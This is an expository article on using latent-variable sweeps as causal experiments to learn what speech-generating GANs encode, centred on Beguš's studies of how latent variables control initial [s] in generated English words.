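# Latent-variable interpolation as a causal test of what a generative model has learned, with an example from speech synthesis

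## How a speech generator turns numbers into sound

Latent-variable interpolation is a method for finding out what a generative model has learned. A generative model is a neural network that turns a short list of numbers, its latent code, into an output such as a picture or a spoken word. Each number is a latent variable. To interpolate one, a researcher changes it in small steps, holds the others fixed, and generates an output at every step. If the pitch of the voice rises along the series and little else changes, that is evidence that the variable controls pitch. Gašper Beguš, a linguist at the University of California, Berkeley, began applying the method to speech around 2020. In *Modeling speech recognition and synthesis simultaneously*, Beguš and Zhou (2022) changed three variables together, and the [s] at the start of generated words disappeared in just over half of the series.

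### Generator and discriminator

The networks in these experiments are generative adversarial networks (GANs). *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the design, which trains two networks against each other. The generator takes a list of random numbers, z, and produces a piece of data. The discriminator takes a piece of data, real or generated, and outputs a single number, which in the speech networks scores how real the sound is. Training adjusts the discriminator so that real recordings score higher than generated ones, and adjusts the generator so that its outputs score higher.

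For the speech networks, the contested quantity is a difference between two averages:

$$V(D,G) = E_x[D(x)] - E_z[D(G(z))]$$

Here D(x) is the discriminator's score for a recording x, and G(z) is the sound the generator makes from z. Training the discriminator raises V, and training the generator lowers it. With a limit on how steeply D may vary, the largest V a discriminator can reach is the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far apart the real and generated sounds are. The recordings appear only in the first average, which doesn't involve the generator, so the generator never receives a recording. Its weights change only in response to the discriminator's scores for its own outputs.

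Nobody labels the latent variables, so the generator learns any link between one of them and a speech sound during training. It can also produce sound sequences that no training recording contains. *Generative Adversarial Phonology* (Beguš, 2020) reports an early experiment in which a vowel directly followed [s] in a few outputs, although every [s] in the training data came before a [p], [t] or [k].

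Donahue, McAuley and Puckette (2018), in *Adversarial Audio Synthesis*, built WaveGAN, the GAN for raw audio that the later speech work adapts. Its input is a list of 100 numbers, each drawn uniformly at random between -1 and 1. A fully connected layer turns the list into a grid of 16 time steps with 1,024 values at each. Five convolutional layers then each quadruple the number of time steps, from 16 to 64, 256, 1,024, 4,096 and finally 16,384. The last layer outputs one value per step, and these 16,384 values are the sound wave. Played at 16,000 samples a second (16 kHz), they last 1.024 seconds.

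Because the first layer is fully connected, every latent variable feeds every part of the grid, and the architecture does not tie any variable to one moment in the word or one property of the voice. The generator also adds no randomness, so the same 100 numbers always give the same wave. If the sound changes between two steps of a sweep, the change therefore comes from the variable that was altered. Sweeps are also fast, since WaveGAN produces an hour of audio in under two seconds.

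The generated speech is rough. Donahue and colleagues trained WaveGAN on the spoken digits "zero" to "nine" and asked listeners to name what they heard. Listeners correctly named 95% of real recordings, but their answers matched an automatic classifier's labels for only 58% of generated ones. Researchers studying these networks therefore have to work with outputs that even a trained phonetician sometimes cannot transcribe.

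### A code that another network can recover

Training a plain GAN does not tie any latent variable to a particular property of the data. *InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) points out that the generator may spread one property over many variables, and that its output may not depend on a special code added to the input. The paper's method divides the input into random noise z and a code c, and trains the generator to produce output from which c can be recovered.

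The reward rests on mutual information, which measures how much one learns about one quantity by observing another. For a code c and a generated sound x = G(z, c), it is the uncertainty (entropy) about the code before hearing the sound, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

$$I(c;x) = H(c) - H(c|x)$$

Computing the second term exactly would take the true probability of every code given every sound, and nobody has that. Chen and colleagues substitute an estimate, Q(c|x), which a neural network supplies. This is the Q-network. A wrong estimate can only lower the average log-probability of the correct code, so the substitution gives a lower bound on the true mutual information:

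$$L(G,Q) = E[\log Q(c|x)] + H(c) \le I(c;x)$$

A code of two bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, has four possible values, so H(c) is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. If the Q-network always puts probability 1 on the correct code, the first term is zero and L reaches its maximum of 1.39. If it puts probability 1/4 on each code, the first term is -1.39 and L is zero. Chen and colleagues measured the bound L for a ten-way code on images of handwritten digits. With the reward, it rose quickly to its maximum of about 2.30. When they attached a Q-network to an ordinary GAN without the reward, the images carried little information about the code.

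Beguš (2020), in *CiwGAN and fiwGAN*, combined this idea with WaveGAN. The full objective is the adversarial loss minus λ times the bound:

$$\min_{G,Q} \max_{D} \; V(D,G) - \lambda L(G,Q)$$

The first term rewards the generator for sounds that the discriminator scores as real speech. The second rewards the generator and the Q-network jointly when the Q-network can recover the code from the sound, and the constant λ sets the weight of this reward relative to realism. In each training cycle, Beguš updates the discriminator five times, then the generator using the discriminator's scores, and then the generator and the Q-network together using the Q-network's errors. The Q-network is a separate network with the same architecture as the discriminator, and it receives only generated sounds during training. Beguš and Zhou call it "twice removed" from the recordings because it learns from a generator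 that has no direct access to them either.

The second term rewards the generator only for making the bits recoverable from its output. If the Q-network can tell a bit's two values apart, the generator earns the full reward whether the bit only switches [s] on and off or also lowers the voice and lengthens the vowel when it switches [s] on.

### One-hot codes and binary codes

Beguš built two versions that differ in the form of the code. In ciwGAN (Categorical InfoWaveGAN) the code is one-hot: one variable is 1 and the rest are 0, so n variables distinguish n classes. In fiwGAN (Featural InfoWaveGAN) the code is binary: each variable is a bit that may be 0 or 1 whatever the others are, so n bits distinguish 2 to the power n classes. The remaining inputs are ordinary noise; a fiwGAN with three bits has 97 noise variables. With four words, the two kinds of code might look like this:

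| Word | One-hot code (ciwGAN) | Binary code (fiwGAN) |
|---|---|---|
| suit | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| sand | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| rag | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| water | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The saving grows quickly. Nine bits give 512 classes, for which a one-hot code would need 512 variables. A binary code also lets words share bits, and a shared bit can stand for something the words have in common. In the table, a first bit of 0 means that the word begins with [s]. A one-hot code cannot do this because each variable belongs to a single class.

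I chose the codes in the table so that one bit marks [s], but training may not produce such an assignment. There are 24 ways to assign the four codes to the four words. In 16 of them, one bit separates the two [s]-words from the other two. In the other 8, the [s]-words have opposite codes, such as (0, 0) and (1, 1), so neither bit marks [s] by itself. A Q-network that recovers the codes perfectly receives the same reward in all 24 cases.

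### Disentanglement

Researchers call a latent space disentangled when each variable controls one property without affecting the others. In Chen and colleagues' example of faces, separate variables would control expression, eye colour, hairstyle and glasses. For speech, one variable might control pitch and another the presence of [s]. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) noted that the field had no widely accepted formal definition of the term, and proved that unlabelled data alone cannot guarantee disentanglement.

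Suppose, for example, that two independent, normally distributed variables with equal variance control pitch and loudness, one each. If we rotate the two axes by 45 degrees, the new variables are also independent and normally distributed, but changing either one now changes both pitch and loudness. A generator built on them produces exactly the same collection of sounds, so the recordings give no reason to prefer the first generator. The theorem covers a much wider range of distributions, and it implies that any preference for separate controls has to come from assumptions built into the model and matched to the data. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on image data, and found that the random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Those models were not GANs, so the theorem applies to speech generators more safely than the experimental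 result does.

Researchers are still studying this question. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) proved in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* that the factors can be recovered, up to their order and the scale of each, if each one changes the output in a direction at right angles to the others. The proof also requires other conditions, including that every combination of factor values be possible. Rotating the pitch and loudness axes would usually break the right angle, so the right-angle assumption rules out the entangled version.

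This is a real advance, but it is of limited help here because the fiwGAN objective contains no term that enforces right angles. Right angles between changes in a waveform are also a weaker condition than a phonetician wants. If one variable altered pitch in the first half of a word and another altered it in the second half, the two changes would be orthogonal even though both are changes of pitch. Whether a given variable cleanly controls one phonetic property therefore has to be measured.

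### Autoencoders, for contrast

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) describes the variational autoencoder, the other common family of generative models with a latent code. It has an encoder, which assigns each piece of data a probability distribution over codes, and a decoder, which turns a code back into data. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the encoder when its distributions are far from a fixed prior. A researcher can therefore take a real recording, find a code for it, change one value and decode the result. This isn't possible with a GAN, because a trained Q-network returns the code bits for a real recording but not the noise variables, which the generator also needs to rebuild it.

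### What speech looks like on a screen

Phoneticians measure speech on two displays. A waveform plots the sound wave over time, and for WaveGAN it is the 16,384 output values in order. A spectrogram plots time from left to right and frequency from bottom to top, with darker shading for more energy. The word "spin" contains nearly everything the experiments measure.

It begins with [s], a hiss made by forcing air through a narrow gap and called frication noise. In the waveform, this noise appears as a dense line with no repeating pattern. In the spectrogram, it appears as a dark patch at high frequencies, which teaching slides from UC San Diego describe as "little black clouds".

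When the lips close for the [p], the waveform goes flat and the spectrogram goes blank. The lips then open with a short burst, which the University of Manitoba's *Identifying sounds in spectrograms* likens to a very thin fricative. The time from this release to the start of vocal-fold vibration is called the voice onset time, a measure Leigh Lisker and Arthur Abramson introduced in 1964, according to Haskins Laboratories' *Legacy* pages. In "pin", this interval is filled by aspiration, a puff of breath that looks like a brief [h] and is almost absent in "spin". In the recordings Beguš used for *Generative Adversarial Phonology*, voice onset time averaged 49.6 milliseconds for [p] at the start of a word and 19.4 milliseconds after [s]. An English speaker who drops the [s] from "spin" therefore also changes the [p], and a generator that has learned English well should do the same.

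During the vowel, the vocal folds vibrate and the waveform repeats. The rate of repetition is the fundamental frequency, or F0, which listeners hear as pitch. On a spectrogram with fine time resolution, each cycle appears as a thin vertical stripe. The formants appear as a few dark horizontal bands across the stripes, at frequencies that the shape of the mouth and throat strengthens. Listeners use formants to identify the vowel. Formants are largely separate from pitch, so a person can sing the same vowel on many notes. WaveGAN's layers often leave a faint tone near the musical note B, which complicates pitch measurement a little because one such B, at 247 Hz, is within the range of human voices.

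The [n] at the end is nasal, meaning that the tongue blocks the mouth and the air leaves through the nose. Like a vowel, it has formants, but they are fainter. English speakers usually nasalize the preceding vowel somewhat too. This is harder to spot, and appears as a weaker lowest formant with some extra resonance around it.

### The recordings

Most of the training words come from two collections of American and other English speech. TIMIT contains 6,300 sentences, ten from each of 630 speakers from eight dialect areas of the United States, with word and sound boundaries marked by hand. LibriSpeech is a much larger collection of audiobook readings. Beguš and Zhou took 4,052 examples of eight words from TIMIT and 757,120 examples of 508 words from LibriSpeech. They cut the TIMIT words out of running sentences and padded them with silence to 1.024 seconds. Some cuts include part of the next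 word. In TIMIT, "dark" comes before "suit", and many slices of "dark" include the start of the [s] in "suit", so a network trained on them may well learn the [s] as part of "dark".

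## Why changing one latent value counts as an experiment

To test whether a latent variable controls a property of the sound, a researcher first has to put a number on the property. Write the generated sound as

$$x = G(\varphi, z)$$

where φ holds the code bits and z the noise variables, and let m(x) be a measurement of the sound. The measurement may be a quantity, such as voice onset time in milliseconds. It may also be a yes-or-no judgement, with m = 1 if the word begins with [s] and m = 0 if it doesn't. Pick one latent variable to test, let u stand for all the other latent values, and write G(t, u) for the sound that results when the tested variable equals t. For one fixed u, the effect of setting the variable to t instead of t₀ is

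$$\tau(u) = m(G(t, u)) - m(G(t_0, u))$$

This is the single-case effect. The average effect is its mean over many random draws of u:

$$\bar{\tau} = E_u[\tau(u)]$$

With the yes-or-no measurement, the average effect is a change in the share of words that begin with [s]. An average of -0.4 could mean that [s] disappeared in 40% of sets and nothing changed in the rest, or that it disappeared in 60% and appeared in 20%.

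The average also depends on which draws it includes. When Beguš swept seven noise variables for *Generative Adversarial Phonology*, he analysed only the 29 sets in which [s] appeared at least once. That is sensible for studying how [s] fades. But in every set he left out, changing the variable had no effect on whether [s] was present, so an average over the 29 would overstate the effect on outputs in general.

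### Both outcomes for the same case

These definitions come from the statistics of experiments on people. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) defines the effect of a treatment on one person as the difference between that person's outcome with the treatment and their outcome with an alternative. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, which Holland calls the fundamental problem of causal inference. A child who spends a year on a new arithmetic course cannot also spend that year on the old one. Experimenters therefore give the two courses to different children, usually at random, and estimate only the average effect.

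A generator removes this problem because a researcher can feed it the same u twice. In the ciwGAN experiments, Beguš held 90 noise variables fixed and changed only the code, and the output changed from "dark" to "water". Beguš, Leban and Gero (2026) make this point formally in *Approaching an unknown communication system by latent space exploration and causal inference*, for a fiwGAN they trained on sperm whale calls. They drew 2,500 lists of noise values and generated a call from each list at every setting of the bit they were testing, so they could measure the bit's effect for each list as well as its average effect.

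Holland warns that even flicking a light switch shows the switch's effect only if we assume the light isn't flickering by itself. With a generator, we can check the corresponding assumption by running it again with the original latent value, which should reproduce the original sound exactly.

As in experiments on people, an effect is always relative to a baseline. A drug trial has a natural baseline, a dose of zero, but a noise variable that runs from -1 to 1 has no "off" position. The claim "z₁₁ removes [s]" is therefore incomplete until the researcher gives both the baseline value and the value compared with it. Beguš and colleagues report effects relative to -1 and relative to 1, and add an estimate based on very small increases, which requires no baseline.

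Each case in this experiment is a list of numbers, and those numbers cause the network to produce a particular synthetic sound. If changing a bit removes [s], we learn how one trained network produces [s], but not how English speakers plan an [s] or whether a second network trained on the same words would use the same bit. Beguš and colleagues call their procedure a proper causal experiment that happens "inside the model's world", and they do not claim to have found causes of anything that whales do.

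### Regression on random inputs

It is natural to think of regression as a search for correlations and of the sweep as the causal test that comes afterwards. For a generator's own inputs this undersells the regression. In a collection of recordings, [s] might go with a high voice merely because the high-voiced speakers happened to read more words with [s]. Nothing like that can happen systematically to a latent variable that a random number generator drew independently of all the others. The outputs in which it happened to equal t are, apart from chance, a fair sample of what the generator would do if a researcher set it to t every time:

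$$E[m \mid \text{variable} = t] = E_u[m(G(t, u))]$$

A regression on randomly generated outputs estimates the left side. The difference between the right side at t and at t₀ is the average effect of changing the latent value from t₀ to t. Sampling the latent values at random already provides the randomization that an experimenter would otherwise have to carry out.

Beguš generated 3,800 outputs from random latent values, found an [s] in 271 of them by inspecting each spectrogram, and regressed the presence of [s] on all 100 variables. He describes the regressions as exploratory, a way to pick variables for later tests, but the design would have supported a causal interpretation. Chance correlations among the predictors were small and inflated the variance of a coefficient by at most about 29%. A better reason for caution is that the estimates are noisy, with only 271 positive cases for 100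 variables. His models were also mostly logistic or close relatives, so their coefficients are on a log-odds scale and do not directly give the average change in the share of outputs with [s].

Zhao and Ding (2021), in *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments*, give the general theory for experiments that randomise several factors at once. They work out which causal effect a least-squares coefficient estimates, without assuming that the outcome follows a straight line. That effect depends on how the researcher codes the factors. Suppose that switching on bit A lowers the share of words with [s] by 80 percentage points when bit B is 0, and by 20 points when bit B is 1. In a regression that includes both bits and their product, if the researcher codes the bits as 0 and 1, the coefficient of A estimates the 80-point effect. If the researcher codes them as -1 and 1, twice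 the coefficient estimates the equally weighted average, 50 points. Both numbers are valid, but a reader needs to know which one a paper reports. They would be equal if A had the same effect at both values of B.

Survey researchers use the same logic in conjoint experiments, where respondents choose between profiles with randomised attributes. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines the effect of one attribute as the change it makes in the probability that respondents choose a profile, averaged over the distribution of the other attributes. A latent variable is like one of those attributes, but a generator's output isn't affected by fatigue or memory of the previous question, as a respondent's answers might be.

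The argument has two limits. A regression covers only the sampled values, normally those in the training range. Beguš found two variables, z₄₁ and z₉₈, that his regressions ranked low but that produced many outputs with [s] at values well outside that range. The argument also requires randomised predictors. Beguš and Zhou chose the three bits for their [s] sweep from a regression on the codes that the Q-network produced for real recordings. Those codes are responses to the recordings, so a bit could correlate with [s] because words with [s] share some other property, such as length. The sweep was therefore needed to show that the bits affect the generator's output at all.

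### What an average can hide

If regression already estimates average effects, a sweep has to earn its place by supplying something else. A small example shows what. Let two independent latent variables a and b, each uniform between -1 and 1, determine a measurement:

$$m = 3a + 2ab$$

Moving a from -1 to 1 changes m by 6 + 4b. Moving b from -1 to 1 changes m by 4a.

| Value of the other variable | Change in m when a moves from -1 to 1 | Change in m when b moves from -1 to 1 |
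|---|---|---|
| -1 | 2 | -4 |
| 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Average over all values | 6 | 0 |
| Average size, ignoring the sign | 6 | 2 |

A regression of m on a and b estimates a slope of 3 for a, which is correct on average, and zero for b. A researcher who screens variables by their average effects would discard b, although b changes m in almost every case. Adding the product ab to the regression would reveal b's effect. But 100 latent variables form 4,950 pairs, and ordinary least squares cannot estimate that many coefficients from 3,800 outputs.

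Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) describe the same problem in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*. They simulated 1,000 cases, again with inputs uniform between -1 and 1. One input raised the outcome by 5 per unit when another input was positive, and lowered it by 5 per unit when the other was negative. They fitted a prediction model to the data and plotted its average response to the first input, and the curve suggested no meaningful relationship. When they drew a separate curve for each case, the curves clearly rose or fell depending on the other input. A sweep over several sets produces the same kind of plot for a generator, with one curve per set.

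Researchers can also average the absolute size of the changes. Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018) did this in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models* when they intervened on groups of internal units in image generators, because the sign of the change might differ from one image to the next. In the small example, b scores 2 this way, so it passes the screen. But measurement errors no longer cancel. If an annotator sometimes hears an [s] in one of two identical sounds, every variable will get a positive score, including variables that do nothing. Such a score therefore needs a comparison with variables known to be inert, or a measurement that always gives the same number for the same sound.

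Averages can also misrepresent the shape of an effect. Suppose that [s] disappears abruptly in every set, but at a different latent value in each. The share of outputs with [s] would then decline smoothly, and someone who saw only the average curve would wrongly conclude that the variable weakens [s] gradually. When Beguš swept z₁₁, the frication did fade gradually within sets and vanished at different values across them, but establishing both facts requires looking at each set separately.

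The last reason to sweep a latent value is that doing so can reveal side effects nobody had thought to look for. All other latent values stay the same, so a researcher can notice an unexpected change by comparing two neighbouring outputs. In Beguš's outputs, as the [s] faded, aspiration of the following stop began to appear in its place. A regression can estimate side effects only for properties that somebody has decided to measure. Beguš had marked the 3,800 random outputs for [s] alone, so no regression on those marks could have revealed the aspiration.

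### Probing

Much research on what networks have learned instead uses probes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a network's internal activations, the numbers that its layers pass along. If the probe predicts well, the activations contain information about the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that this does not show that the network depends on the information, which may be left over from earlier processing.

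Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that how accurately a probe reads information from a model's activations can be a poor guide to whether those activations affect the model's answer. They studied an image model that counts simple shapes. In its final layers, a probe could read the total count from the activations at a single object with more than 90% accuracy, but replacing those activations with ones from an image with a different count did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe was much less accurate at the same places, but the replacement changed the answer from two to one, or from one to two.

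In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between what a probe can decode and what a model uses, in a language model that judged statements true or false. They broke its activations into thousands of features and removed small groups of them. Removing random features flipped 1% of the model's answers. Removing features that the truth probe relied on, but that the answer wasn't especially sensitive to, flipped 6%. Removing features that the probe relied on and the answer was sensitive to flipped up to 27%. So the probe did pick out features that affected the answers, but its weights were a poor guide to which features the model used.

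A regression of [s] on latent variables can use the same arithmetic as a probe of hidden activations, but a random number generator sets the latent values, and the network generates the sound from them. Hidden activations are effects of the latent values, so an activation can correlate with [s] without helping to produce it. The same reasoning applies to the Q-network: training draws the code at random, so if a well-trained Q-network can recover the code from the sound, the code must affect the sound. A sweep can then show which property of the sound carries the code.

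### Four claims about a variable

Researchers describe their results in words that range from "affects" to "represents", and the stronger words need more evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, checked 186 claims in 50 papers on the internals of models. They judged that readers could interpret roughly half of the claims as stronger than the method supported. It helps to separate four claims about latent variables and [s], each stronger than the one above it.

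| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The variable affects [s] | Two outputs that differ in [s] and share all other latent values |
| It affects [s] selectively | Measurements of other properties in the same sets |
| The generator relies mainly on it for [s] | A comparison with the other variables, including sets in which this one stays fixed |
| The generator has learned [s] as a unit | The same effect across words, voices and neighbouring sounds, and tests of rival descriptions |

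If the measurement is sound, a single set can establish that the variable affects [s], which is unusual. Joshi and colleagues, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, rank questions about what would have happened in a particular case above questions about average effects. They consider such questions very hard to answer for language models, because the answer depends on a causal model that specifies what stays fixed. In a latent sweep, the generator is the causal model and u is what stays fixed. Learning how often the effect occurs still takes many random sets.

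Selectivity is harder to achieve. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) tested several ways of altering one grammatical property inside the language model BERT. They scored each method on completeness, meaning how thoroughly it changed the target, and on selectivity, meaning how little it disturbed another property. For every method, there was a trade-off between the two. Latent sweeps may face the same trade-off, since a larger change in the latent value could remove [s] in more sets but also disturb more of the word. Some accompanying changes are correct English, however, such as the aspiration of [p] in a word that loses its [s]. A researcher should therefore decide before the sweep which changes the language requires, and treat only the others as evidence of poor selectivity.

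A variable can affect [s] selectively and still play a minor part in ordinary outputs. Joshi and colleagues stress that an intervention sufficient to change a behaviour need not involve the mechanism that normally produces it. One can check this by fixing the variable, letting the others vary, and measuring how much variation in [s] remains. In the example m = 3a + 2ab, fixing a removes 87% of the variance of m on average, so m depends mainly on a. Control may be more spread out in real generators. *GAN Dissection* (2018) switched internal units of image generators on and off and found that objects such as trees tend to depend on more than one unit. Beguš and Zhou changed their three bits together, so their result applies to the group and can't be attributed to any single bit.

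A sweep can support the claim that a generator has learned [s] as a unit only by ruling out other accounts of what the variable stands for. Joshi and colleagues make a similar distinction for language models, between controlling a behavior and finding the variable that represents it. If adding a certain direction to the activations reliably makes a model more polite, that shows the direction can be used to control politeness, but not that the model has an internal variable for it. A bit that removes [s] might control any high-frequency noise at the start of a word, in which case it should also weaken the "sh" in "ship". It might also shift the output from one cluster of words to another, and then the vowel and the final consonant should change along with the [s].

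Beguš and Zhou write that initial [s] is "causally represented" by their three bits. The [s] disappeared in 11 of their 20 sets, and in about eight of those nothing else of importance changed. That is good evidence that the bits affect [s], and fair evidence that they often affect it selectively. "Represented" suggests the strongest of the four claims. To support it, Beguš and Zhou would also need to vary the same bits in words that begin with "sh" or [f].

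## Finding the dimensions to test and sweeping them

In a generator with 100 latent variables, most have little effect on any one speech sound, so a researcher has to find the few that matter before sweeping them. Beguš developed a way to do this in *Generative Adversarial Phonology*, using the English contrast between "spit" and "pit". He screened all 100 variables on random outputs, tested the best candidates on new outputs, and then swept them one at a time.

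### The recordings and the network

The training data were 5,463 short slices of TIMIT, each starting at the beginning of a word. Of these, 4,930 start with [p], [t] or [k] followed by a vowel, as in "pit", and the other 533 (9.8%) have an [s] before the [p], [t] or [k], as in "spit". Beguš inspected the network's outputs at five points in training and chose the last, after 12,255 training steps, because he could not measure the earlier outputs reliably.

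He first checked whether the generator had learned the English pattern. He measured voice onset time in 156 generated words with [s] and 158 without, and compared the results with voice onset times in the recordings.

| | Mean voice onset time after [s] | Without [s] | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training recordings | 24.6 ms | 57.0 ms | 32.4 ms |
| Generated words | 38.7 ms | 61.5 ms | 22.8 ms |

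The generator had learned the pattern imperfectly. In 19 of the 156 words with [s], voice onset time was longer than after any [s] in the training data. This check is worth copying, partly because it helps predict the results of the sweep. If a variable removes [s] from this network's words, voice onset time should rise by about 23 milliseconds, so a rise of that size is not a side effect.

### Screening all 100 variables

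For the screen, Beguš marked which of his 3,800 random outputs contained [s]. He did not count the noise after a [t], which can resemble a short [s] before vowels like the one in "tea". He counted an [s] even when no stop followed it, which never happens in the training words. By these rules, 271 outputs (7.13%) contained [s], a little below the share in the recordings.

He then fitted a logistic regression, which models the probability p that an output contains [s]:

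$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 z_1 + \dots + \beta_{100} z_{100}$$

The odds of [s] are p/(1-p). In a reduced model that leaves out 23 unhelpful variables, the coefficient of z₁₁ is -1.36, so moving z₁₁ from 1 to -1 multiplies the odds by e^2.72, or about 15.

A straight-line model would miss a variable that produces [s] only in the middle of its range. Beguš therefore fitted four additive models, which replace each term βz with a smooth curve, as well as two straight-line models. The six models differ mainly in how they shrink or drop weak variables. The curves were nearly straight, and all six models gave similar results. Seven variables (z₅, z₁₁, z₁₄, z₂₆, z₂₉, z₄₉ and z₇₄) were much more strongly associated with [s] than the rest.

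Two other methods gave mostly the same result. A lasso regression, which pushes weak coefficients towards zero, ranked the same seven variables highest. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, also ranked them highest on one measure of importance, but on another z₅ came 8th and z₇₄ came 18th. Beguš gave that second ranking little weight because the forest misclassified 74% of the outputs that contained [s]. However, z₇₄ also behaved differently from the other six in the sweep.

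With 271 positive cases for 100 variables, the screen is quite reliable for the top seven. Their coefficients are between 1.27 and 1.37 in size, with standard errors of about 0.17, so each is at least seven standard errors from zero. Their order means nothing, since the differences between them are smaller than one standard error. The screen is much less reliable for variables below the drop. A variable with a true coefficient of 0.3 would nearly double the odds of [s] across its training range, yet could easily look like noise. Beguš calls the cutoff at seven "somewhat arbitrary" and thinks that other variables probably influence [s] too.

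### Testing the group on new outputs

The highest of 100 noisy estimates are likely to be too high, because chance helps put some variables in the top group. The candidates therefore need to be tested on outputs that weren't used to choose them. Beguš set all seven to 1 or -1, whichever favoured [s], drew the other 93 variables at random, and generated 100 outputs. Of these, 73 contained an [s] or a similar sound. The wording suggests a slightly looser criterion than in the screen, but no plausible loosening would explain the rise from 7% to 73%.

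The result also fits the regression reasonably well. The reduced model gives a 96% probability of [s] when the seven variables are at their favourable ends and all the others are at zero. An observed rate below 96% is unsurprising, because random values of the other variables would lower the average and logistic regression tends to exaggerate coefficients when positive cases are scarce.

Each of the seven values lies within the training range, but the combination almost certainly never occurred in training, since the chance that a random draw puts all seven within 0.1 of their favourable ends is less than one in a billion. A useful control would have been to set seven low-ranked variables to 1 or -1 in the same way, to see whether extreme values produce more [s] regardless of which variables take them. The test also changes all seven variables together, so one or two of them could have no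 effect.

### Testing the ranking one variable at a time

If the screening coefficients measure something real, variables with larger coefficients should produce more [s] when a researcher changes them one at a time. Beguš tested this on 31 variables, the 25 with the highest coefficients and six more taken from every fifth place below those. That would put the lowest at about 55th, so the test did not reach the bottom of the list.

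He set each variable in turn to 4.5 or -4.5 and labelled 100 outputs for each, 3,100 in all. A single variable produces a high share of [s] only at values well outside the training range (he took z₁₁ as far as -25). He used the same 100 random draws of the remaining values throughout, so differences between variables could not come from differences in the draws.

The share of outputs with [s] rose with the size of the screening coefficient (p < 0.0001). Manipulating low-ranked variables such as z₉₀, z₉, z₄ and z₇ left it close to the 7% found in random outputs. However, the low-ranked z₄₁ and z₉₈ produced [s] far more often than their estimates suggested, and z₁₄, one of the seven, produced a noise between [s] and aspiration that was hard to classify. The test supports the ranking as a whole but gives no particular reason to stop at seven variables.

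A steep drop in the estimates is a good reason to test the variables above it, but it is weak evidence that each of them controls the sound. In *Exploring How Generative Adversarial Networks Learn Phonological Representations*, Chen and Elsner (2023) trained a ciwGAN on English syllables and looked for variables that control nasal consonants such as [n]. They screened 3,840 outputs, and again seven variables stood clearly above the rest. When they swept the candidates from -5 to 5 on 100 random draws of the other values, only z₁₃ and z₉₀ strongly controlled the consonant. The screen also picked out seven variables for nasal vowels, but none of them changed the vowels in a regular way.

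### The sweep

Beguš varied his seven variables one at a time, from -4.5 to 4.5 in steps of 0.5, and held the other 99 fixed, so each sweep gave 19 outputs. He chose 4.5 by inspection, since the loudness of [s] changed little beyond about 3.5.

His analysis covers 29 random draws of the fixed values. He used the same draws for all seven variables, giving 203 possible trajectories, one for each variable and draw. The analysis includes 161 of them, presumably because the other 42 had no [s] to measure. Annotation of each trajectory stopped once [s] had disappeared, which left 1,088 measured outputs, an average of about 6.8 of the 19 in each trajectory.

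Seven steps starting from -4.5 reach only -1.5, so in a typical trajectory the [s] had disappeared by about the time the variable entered the training range. This makes sense, since few random outputs contain [s], but it means that most of the fading Beguš measured took place at values the generator never received in training.

### Why he measured [s] against the vowel

In each of the 1,088 outputs, Beguš measured the maximum intensity of the [s] and of the vowel after it with Praat, a standard program for phonetic analysis. The [s] got quieter along the sweep. By itself that would not show that the variable controls [s], because a variable that turned down the volume of the whole word would have the same effect. He therefore analysed a ratio:

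$$R = \frac{I_s}{I_s + I_V}$$

Here I_s is the intensity of the [s] and I_V is the intensity of the vowel. If R falls, the [s] is weakening relative to the vowel.

He appears to have put decibel values straight into this formula, which makes the correction slightly imperfect. Decibels are logarithmic, so turning down the whole word subtracts the same number from both intensities and shifts the ratio a little.

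| Case | [s] | Vowel | Ratio R | [s] minus vowel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70 dB | 75 dB | 0.483 | -5 dB |
| Whole word 10 dB quieter | 60 dB | 65 dB | 0.480 | -5 dB |
| Only the [s] 10 dB quieter | 60 dB | 75 dB | 0.444 | -15 dB |
| Only the vowel 10 dB louder | 70 dB | 85 dB | 0.452 | -15 dB |

A general drop in volume changes the ratio less than a tenth as much as an equal drop in [s] alone. The ratio therefore controls for overall volume well enough, though subtracting the two decibel values would do so exactly. Neither measure distinguishes a weaker [s] from a louder vowel. Beguš also plotted the intensity of [s] by itself, which does distinguish them, and it fell.

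The ratio declined clearly for six of the seven variables (p = 0.0006 or less for each), but not for z₇₄ (p = 0.25). The statistical model included a separate curve for each trajectory, so a few unusual words are unlikely to have produced the result.

Beguš rescaled each trajectory so that 0 marks the most extreme value with [s] and 1 marks the last value before [s] disappeared. An [s] that is about to disappear is likely to be weak already, so some decline towards 1 could come from the choice of end point alone. The same procedure produced no clear decline for z₇₄, which is some evidence against this explanation. Sweeping a few low-ranked variables in the same way would have been a better control.

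### What the seven variables do to the noise

Seven variables that all switch [s] on and off may still produce different kinds of [s]. Beguš compared them on three measures of how the noise's energy is spread over frequencies. The centre of gravity is the average frequency, weighted by energy. Skew describes whether the energy trails off further above or below that average. Kurtosis, roughly speaking, is high when most of the energy lies in a narrow peak and a little lies far from it. He measured [s] at both ends of each trajectory, where it was strongest and just before it disappeared, and divided each [s] into ten equal slices to follow changes within the sound.

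He compared the average level of each measure for the other six variables with its level for z₁₁, making 18 comparisons at each end. Just before [s] disappeared, 2 of the 18 differences were significant at the 5% level, about what chance would produce. Where [s] was strongest, 7 were significant, 5 of them in kurtosis. The average centre of gravity did not differ reliably, but for most of the variables it rose and fell differently over the course of the [s] than it did for z₁₁.

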